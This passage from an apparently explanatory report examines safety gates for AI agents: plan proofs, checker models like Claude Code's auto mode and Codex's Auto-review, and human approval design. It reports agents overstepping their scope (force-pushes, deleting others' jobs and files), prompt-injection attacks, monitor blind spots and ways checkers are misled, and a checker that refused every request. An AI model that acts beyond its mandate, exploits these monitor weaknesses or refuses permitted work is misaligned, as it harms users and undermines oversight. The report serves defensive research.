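Planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each turn of the conversation, depending on the model, and about 5 to 8 seconds at the 99th percentile. Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies, so the average cost of an airline task with Opus rose from $0.32 without a gate to $0.80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

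### Checking a workflow once, before deployment

Some agents follow a workflow in which a developer has already fixed the steps and the connections between them, so they don't need a new plan for each task. The model fills in the content and chooses among the branches. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such workflows before deployment. The tool reads workflows from four common agent frameworks, including LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, and converts each workflow into a graph of steps.

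Six checks then look for faults in the graph's structure. For example, a developer might add a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forget to connect it to the sending step. Tests that use only urgent emails would miss the mistake. Agentproof finds that the drafting step has no exit and reports the path that leads to it.

Another check tests whether the agent can reach a sensitive tool without human review. Agentproof removes every human step from the workflow graph and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some path avoids review. This stronger check is optional. The basic version only tests whether the workflow has a human step somewhere, which could be on a different branch from the sensitive tool.

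The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. Real workflows are usually much smaller. The researchers tested fault detection on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. They wrote these workflows themselves and put faults in them, so the results don't show how common such faults are.

Agentproof also checks rules about the order of steps, and here it can err in both directions. It treats every branch as possible, so it may report a violation on a path that the workflow's own conditions rule out. It can also miss a real violation because of how it defines "must follow". One of its sample policies is meant to require approval for deploying software:

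```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

Agentproof treats this rule as broken only if a second deployment happens before an approval. A workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval would pass. Even if the agent did ask, the rule puts the approval after the deployment, too late to prevent it.

The graph can also be wrong. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it wrongly labels a review step called "manager sign-off" as a language-model step. Developers can avoid this by marking human steps explicitly.

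### Refining a request into tool calls

Soteria and Agentproof need someone to write the rules in advance. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, derive them from the user's request. In their example, the user writes "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." A language model turns this into one formal goal, a transfer with a recipient, an amount and a threshold. A second call to a model refines the goal into tool calls whose preconditions and postconditions form a chain:

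| Step | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the balance | Nothing | The balance is known |
| 2. Transfer $500 to Alice | The balance is known | The transfer is complete |

As the agent works, the gate keeps a list of the postconditions established so far. If the agent tries to transfer the money before checking the balance, the gate blocks the transfer and returns an instruction to check the balance first. The transfer also requires the user's confirmation. Before the task starts, however, RefineAct checks only the plan's syntax. It doesn't prove that the steps achieve the goal.

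That matters in this example because the transfer requires a known balance but not, as the user specified, one above $1,000. If the account holds $600, the agent can check the balance and meet the precondition, and only the user's confirmation would then prevent the payment. A proof that the steps satisfy the original goal would have revealed the missing condition, provided the goal stated it correctly.

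Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks in which a language model simulated the tools. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The checks added 20.1 seconds to each task, which took 33.7 seconds without them. The agents used an OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models may do better both with and without the checks.

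The gate sent 292 proposed actions back for revision, and the agent found an acceptable alternative in 68% of cases. The rate was 95% for software development and 51% for home devices and robots. After three failed attempts, the agent may carry out its last proposal anyway, unless that proposal is to declare the task finished.

### What the proof assumes

A proof about a plan depends on the tools behaving as their contracts specify. Suppose the airline's tool for computing hours ignores time zones and reports 22 hours for a booking that is 30 hours old. The repaired plan would cancel the booking, and every step of the proof would still be valid. Soteria tests each result against the tool's postcondition, so it would detect a cancellation tool that returned a reservation that was still active. It would detect a plausible but wrong number only if the postcondition specified how to compute the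 right one.

The same applies when a plan leaves a judgement to a language model, such as which flights suit the customer. The plan states a condition that the answer must meet, for example that each flight has enough seats. The proof assumes that the answer meets this condition. Soteria checks the answer at run time and, if it fails, asks the model again or stops the task.

The rules also have to be right, and a model that translates them from a written policy can get them wrong, as described earlier.

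Finally, the proof requires that nothing relevant changes between a check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* points out that agents normally assume this. The cancellation plan takes the current time as an input, which stays fixed once the plan starts. If the booking is 23 hours and 55 minutes old at the start and the agent takes ten minutes to reach the cancellation, it cancels too late. The customer's flight could also depart between the NoFlown check and the cancellation. The airline can prevent both problems by having the cancellation tool repeat the checks as it cancels.

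Soteria also requires plans to have no loops, because its verifier follows each path from start to finish. CaMeLoT accepts loops by assuming they may repeat any number of times. This assumption covers every real run but can make CaMeLoT reject a safe plan.

### Which tasks suit plan proofs

Bookings and refunds nearly meet these conditions. The agent needs only a few tools, and each works on records with definite fields, such as a price or a departure time. The company usually controls both the tools and the database, so it can write accurate contracts and make the final tool recheck anything that may have changed.

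Cloud configuration also suits this approach. With Terraform, a widely used tool, engineers describe the servers and networks they want in a file, and the tool lists the changes it would make before making them. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) explains that a correct file must have valid syntax, match the cloud provider's definitions, refer consistently to other resources and comply with company policy. A program can test all four requirements. *ARPaCCino* (2025) gives an example rule that inspects the planned changes and rejects any virtual machine without exactly four processor cores.

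The running system may still differ from the file, for example because an engineer changed a setting by hand. This is called configuration drift, and *RIVA* (2026) describes agents that look for it by running commands on the live system. An old proof doesn't cover settings that have changed since, so the builder should refresh the facts before verifying a new plan.

Open web browsing doesn't meet the conditions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, note that pages often change while an agent is deciding what to do. An advertisement may load over the button the agent meant to click, a price may rise, or a login code may expire. The agent's operator doesn't control these sites and can't write a dependable contract for what a click will do.

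General work in a command shell is difficult for a different reason. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) explains that shell commands accept plain text with no declared types, and that their effects depend on the options and on the state of the files. For example, `rm` deletes a file but fails on a folder unless the user adds `-r`, which deletes the folder and everything inside. To derive a specification for `rm` alone, the paper's system generated more than 8.7 million combinations of arguments and file states, even with at most four options per command.

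Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands, so contracts for common commands are feasible. But no general contract for `python3` can describe what an arbitrary script will do. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts therefore needs a sandbox or a check on each script, even if the rest of its plan has been proved safe.

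## Using a second model as the checker

Fixed rules and proofs are poorly suited to deciding whether an action fits a vague request. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule could require the user to give the job's exact name, but it would also block many requests that any colleague would understand. A language model can read the conversation and judge whether the user meant this job. Its judgement may be wrong, but it can cover cases that nobody has managed to write a rule for.

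### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. Anthropic describes three tiers. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and whatever the user's narrow rules permit. The second allows file edits inside the project. In the third, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

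The first two tiers save time and money because most routine coding doesn't wait for the classifier, but harmful edits inside the project skip it too. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old build files. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were project edits that skipped the classifier. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions in the cleanup tasks, where agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state when the expected command was unavailable.

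The classifier itself works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision. The repeated input costs little, because the model can reuse most of its earlier processing. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
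|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only remove blocks, not add them. It cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also allowed dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked. A company running a payment system might prefer to use the first stage alone, despite the extra false alarms.

The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

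### What the checker reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier that, for example, a branch is "definitely" its own. It also removes tool outputs, where prompt injections usually arrive. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When it supplied only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

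The drawback of this design is that the classifier lacks information it may need. If the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't see the earlier query output that showed who owns the job. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with nine models as checkers. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. Adding the tool outputs reduced this to 4%.

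Ordinary software can give the classifier some facts without passing on everything the agent has read. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks the project's status itself and gives the classifier the result.

The text of a command may not show what it will do, as with `python3 setup.py` earlier. *Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a program that the user had asked the agent to run also did hidden damage. With auto mode's classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when the classifier was replaced by a checker that read a report of the command's effects in a sandbox. Both checkers used the same OpenAI model, so the difference came from their methods and the information they were given, but auto mode might have scored differently with Anthropic's own model.

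Asking the checker to predict the effects isn't an adequate substitute for observing them. In the researchers' own agent set-up, predictions reduced harm as much as observation did, but the checker blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks when it used predictions, compared with 1.0% when it used observed effects.

### When the checker misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of later, similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits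 outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic's current rules define consent more narrowly. According to *Permission modes*, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the user also has to name the branch. The approval normally covers one action. No request can override certain blocks, such as the ban on sending private data outside. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, but the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. A limit that must always hold therefore belongs in a fixed deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

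When an agent delegates part of its task to a helper agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything the helper does appears authorised, even if the user never agreed to it. Auto mode therefore checks the delegated task before the helper starts, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

Vague requests produce many more misses than Anthropic's figures suggest. In Ji and colleagues' test, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions that reached it and stopped 31.9% of the permitted ones. Yang and colleagues used the same requests to test Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions while the agents worked. The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as "only artifacts owned by alex", and had the checkers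 judge the same actions again:

| | Misses: original request | Misses: limits stated | False alarms: original request | False alarms: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. A checker couldn't have detected the limit from that information, though a cautious one could still have refused the actions because the request was unclear. The high miss rates therefore mostly measure how checkers handle missing information.

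Stating the limits also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will leave some out.

### Evidence from real sessions

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, it published a comparison with manual approval. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

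These figures don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Anthropic also doesn't report what share of each group its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked action also triggers a flag. For every 100,000 sessions of each type, serious harm would then occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse overall. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it appears.

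The groups may also have been doing different work, since users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions offer more chances to damage something important. But auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more time to do harm. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids both problems because people and auto mode judged the same commands. Auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous ones.

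Two outside evaluations tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Claude models ran without it, so the agents' own resistance explains nearly all of that result. A checker made more difference for Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.

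Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version could recognise a malicious package if the project's normal instructions told the agent to install it.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. The published data covers only Claude Code, so it provides little evidence of how well the checker works for emails or calendar changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

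### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature, Auto-review, which examines only actions that need to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and asked the user in 3.

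OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, it reads tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, such as looking up who owns a job. But this access can also expose it to injected text and the agent's arguments.

In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code or leak data. Including attacks that attempted destructive deletions or data tampering lowers the refusal rate for prompt injection to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter. OpenAI's results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because each company used its own test cases.

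Both products limit how long an agent can keep trying after refusals. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three in a row or 20 in a session. A Codex user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

The reviewer rates separately how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Yang and colleagues found that, even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. In 15 of the 16, its reasons mentioned that the action was small or reversible. OpenAI could fix this weakness with ordinary code that refuses any action with a low authorisation rating, though this would cause more false alarms.

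A reviewer also has to be switched on to prevent harm. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on several reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when the agent had full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review active, and deleted the home directory by mistake.

### Why a model's verdict is not a guarantee

Both companies state that their checkers can't guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't claim it protects against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that Anthropic described auto mode as a best-effort convenience feature after a researcher reported a working attack. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security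 Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

A model may also give different verdicts on the same input, unlike a fixed rule. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An auditor therefore can't confirm a past decision just by running the check again.

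#### Errors shared by checker and agent

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions, and the checker misses 10% of harmful actions in general. If the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, 10 get through. But if half of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that the checker tends to share, and it misses 80% of those and 10% of the rest, 45 get through. The miss rate therefore has to be measured on the agent's own mistakes, because artificial cases may not include the misunderstandings the two models share.

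An agent and its checker are likely to share blind spots when one company trains both models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker, while Claude Code and Codex each paired two models from the same developer. Using another developer's model as the checker may help, but it can't supply information the checker lacks. When the researchers gave nine models the 143 out-of-scope actions along with the original requests, the models missed between 29% and 87% of them. The set-up that best separated out-of-scope actions from permitted ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

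#### Drift after an update

An update to either model can change the error rates, and the March 2026 figures for auto mode come from an earlier version of the checker. Its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. The rules in March also blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, which Anthropic now allows by default.

A stronger model isn't always a better checker. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, the number of out-of-scope actions missed fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but false alarms on 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In Codex, a stronger reviewer missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the default reviewer missed 77.

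Updating the agent can have a similar effect, because a new agent proposes different actions and makes different mistakes. Anyone who relies on such a checker should keep a set of labelled actions from their own agent and measure both error rates again whenever either model or the rules change. When the agent changes, they should also add actions from the new one, since the old set won't contain its mistakes.

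## Designing a human approval step that catches errors

When neither fixed rules nor a second model can settle whether an action should run, the decision usually goes to a person. Researchers studied how reliably people make such decisions in hospitals, airports and web browsers long before there were AI agents to supervise.

### What research on alarms and warnings found

People tend to check an automatic system less when it is reliable, which psychologists call automation complacency. They also tend to accept what the system proposes even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners,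 and simple practice didn't eliminate it. A developer who writes code while an agent works in another window is in the same position. We can therefore expect approvers to miss errors, but we can't predict how many from the review, because that depends on the task.

People also miss more when there is rarely anything to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

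There are two possible explanations. People may become worse at telling dangerous items from harmless ones, or they may become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of dangerous items a person flags, F is the share of harmless items they flag, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The measure d′ is how well the person distinguishes dangerous items from harmless ones, and c is how reluctant they are to flag an item.

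Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of dangerous items and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag items and c rises to 0.9, they flag only 65% of dangerous items and 1.5% of harmless ones. Misses rise from 10% to 35%, although d′ hasn't changed.

Reluctance explains most of the effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, the measure of reluctance, c, shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity, d′, showed no reliable change. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

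This shift may not be the same size when people approve an agent's commands. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people who approve commands seldom get that feedback. Approving a command also differs from searching a picture because the evidence of danger may not be on the screen.

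#### Browser warnings

Warnings can also lose their effect through repetition, which is called habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how real users responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings. They clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, although many security experts had concluded that people ignore browser warnings regardless of their content.

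The results differed much more for warnings about SSL, the technology that secures a connection to a website. Users clicked through a third of these in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign that design strongly influences what people do. The two browsers' users may have differed in other ways, but the low rates still show that people don't ignore every warning. People probably pay less attention to agents' approval requests, because a browser shows a malware warning only when it detects a possible threat, while many agents ask for approval of routine commands.

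#### Drug alerts

Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions is a closer match. The doctor is a busy expert, the alerts interrupt other work, and most of them don't matter. At a hospital in Leuven, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions over two years, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

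An override can be the right decision, though. Experts in those 23 studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices where the software had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the alerts they still received. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

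The approval rate for an agent's actions doesn't measure how well reviewers catch dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but if 99% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Measuring how many dangerous commands people let through requires showing them commands that are known to be dangerous.

### One dangerous command per session

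In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

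The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow from these numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
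| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who clicks through every prompt adds very little to a good automatic check. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught only 5% (second column). If each command had needed approval from both, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This supports the idea behind the attention budget described earlier, but not the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, because those who approve quickly may see more prompts in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

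#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic designed this study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer working on a live system. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%, though auto mode's low false-alarm rate in earlier tests makes it unlikely that excessive blocking explains its score.

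These objections can't easily explain a gap this large. Even if developers refused dangerous commands three times as often when working on their own code, they would refuse only about 41% of them.

Other experiments found much higher catch rates when dangerous requests were common. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 requests were overreach, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of them. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to rarity, but the pattern is consistent with the research on visual search. A test full of dangerous requests will therefore make an approval step look better than it is.

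#### Prompts that people turn off

Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. At the software company Gusto, fatigue from the prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing them entirely.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it's dangerous. But the higher rate shows that people read plans and are willing to turn them down.

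### What the approval screen should show

A careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval screen doesn't show what makes it harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks normal, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

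The study compared four screens for such requests. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, with links to the logged events so that the reviewer could check this. It didn't indicate whether sending the attachment broke the user's rule.

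Eighty volunteers took part, with 20 using each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
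| Organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The fuller screens made reviewers better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but also readier to refuse, and refusals of harmless requests rose too. In signal detection terms, the pooled figures show d′, which measures how well reviewers tell the two kinds of request apart, rising from about 1.3 with the first screen to 1.8 with the last. Over the same range, c, which measures reluctance to refuse, falls from about 0.75 to 0.19.

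Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth screen than with the third, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The fourth screen saved about 5 seconds per decision. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps; participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

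The consequence statement can be wrong. In a separate test, the monitor that produces these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary and has less reason to look further. The researchers suggest a follow-up study with deliberately wrong summaries to see whether reviewers notice.

The study's main weakness as a guide to practice is its even split between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the study. With the consequence screen, they would let 2 or 3 harmful requests through, refuse 140 harmless ones and spend about nine hours on the reviews. With the conventional prompt, they would let 5 or 6 harmful requests through. In practice, people would probably become more reluctant to refuse requests, so they would refuse fewer harmless ones and approve more harmful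 ones.

### When to ask

The timing of an approval request affects how much work an error can spoil. Zhou, Roy and colleagues studied this in *When Should Users Check?* (2026), using agents that carry out long tasks such as filling a shopping cart. They first watched eight people supervise real agents and repeatedly saw the same sequence. The person checks whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, the person goes back through the steps to find the first error and tells the agent how to correct it. The agent then redoes everything from that point.

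This suggests a way to calculate the best time to ask. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) · R(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) · (t_diagnose + t_correct + t_redo + R(m − 1))

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j where the first error could occur. R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step k. The t terms are the times needed to confirm the result, find the error, explain the correction and redo the spoiled steps. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the value of j that makes the total smallest.

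The formula balances interruptions against repeated work. In the shopping task, the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time. The chance of eight correct steps in a row is 0.875⁸, or 34%, so a user who checks only at the end will usually discover that there is an error and have to search all eight steps for it. The chance of four correct steps in a row is 59%, and a user who checks then has only four steps to search. The formula gives fewer checks for a more reliable agent.

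Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who each supervised simulated agents in three kinds of task. Tasks took 228.9 seconds on average when people confirmed at the calculated points, compared with 264.7 seconds when they confirmed only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

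Those figures measure time saved on errors that the agent could correct. They don't show that people caught more errors, and the study didn't include a version with a check after every step. The participants also had good reason to stay alert, because six of their seven tasks contained an error. An action that nobody can undo needs approval before it runs, even if the formula shows that a later check would save time. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

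In the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they had noticed that something looked wrong, but the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself. A gate that pauses the agent while waiting for approval avoids giving the impression that the agent will fix the error.

### Building the approval step

The best-supported design rule is to ask for approval rarely. This saves time and can also make dangerous actions a larger share of the requests. The gate in the first section's example stopped 67 of 1,000 actions, and 18 of them were dangerous. If it referred those 67 to a person, 27% of the requests would be dangerous. If a person reviewed all 1,000, only 2% would be dangerous, and the reviewer would probably miss more of them. However, the two dangerous actions that the gate allowed would run without review.

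Hospitals have also tried reducing the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, after which doctors accepted more of them.

Asking users to approve a plan is a good way to ask them less often. One decision can cover twenty steps, people evidently think about plans, and errors can be caught before they spoil any work. But approving a plan helps only to the extent that the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions. The approval step therefore has to stop the agent when it departs from an approved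 plan, and irreversible actions still need their own approval.

The request should show the real arguments and what they will do. In the four-screen study, the arguments alone were associated with a drop in harmful approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%, and uninformative prompts also played a part in some of the 290 reports of damaged files. For the branch deletion, a better screen might look like this:

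```
You asked for:   "clean up old branches"
Action:          delete 14 branches on the shared server
Consequence:     5 contain colleagues' work that exists nowhere else
Can be undone:   no, for those 5
Evidence:        list of branches, last authors, merge status
```

Software should fill in these lines from the tool call and the server's records, because the agent may be mistaken or misleading about its own work. If the server's records don't show who last worked on a branch, the screen should list this as unknown. The approval, like a gate's verdict, must cover only the exact arguments on the screen.

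The first line quotes the user, so the reviewer can compare the action with the request itself rather than a memory of it. No experiment has isolated how much this helps people; the four-screen study added the user's instructions and the agent's history at the same time. As described earlier, stating the limits of the task sharply reduced misses by model checkers.

#### Time, authority and rotation

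Reviewers need enough time to read each request. With the two screens that showed the most information, people took at least twice as long as with the conventional prompt and made better decisions. At 33 seconds each, 25 requests take about 14 minutes, which fits into a working day, but 500 would take more than four and a half hours.

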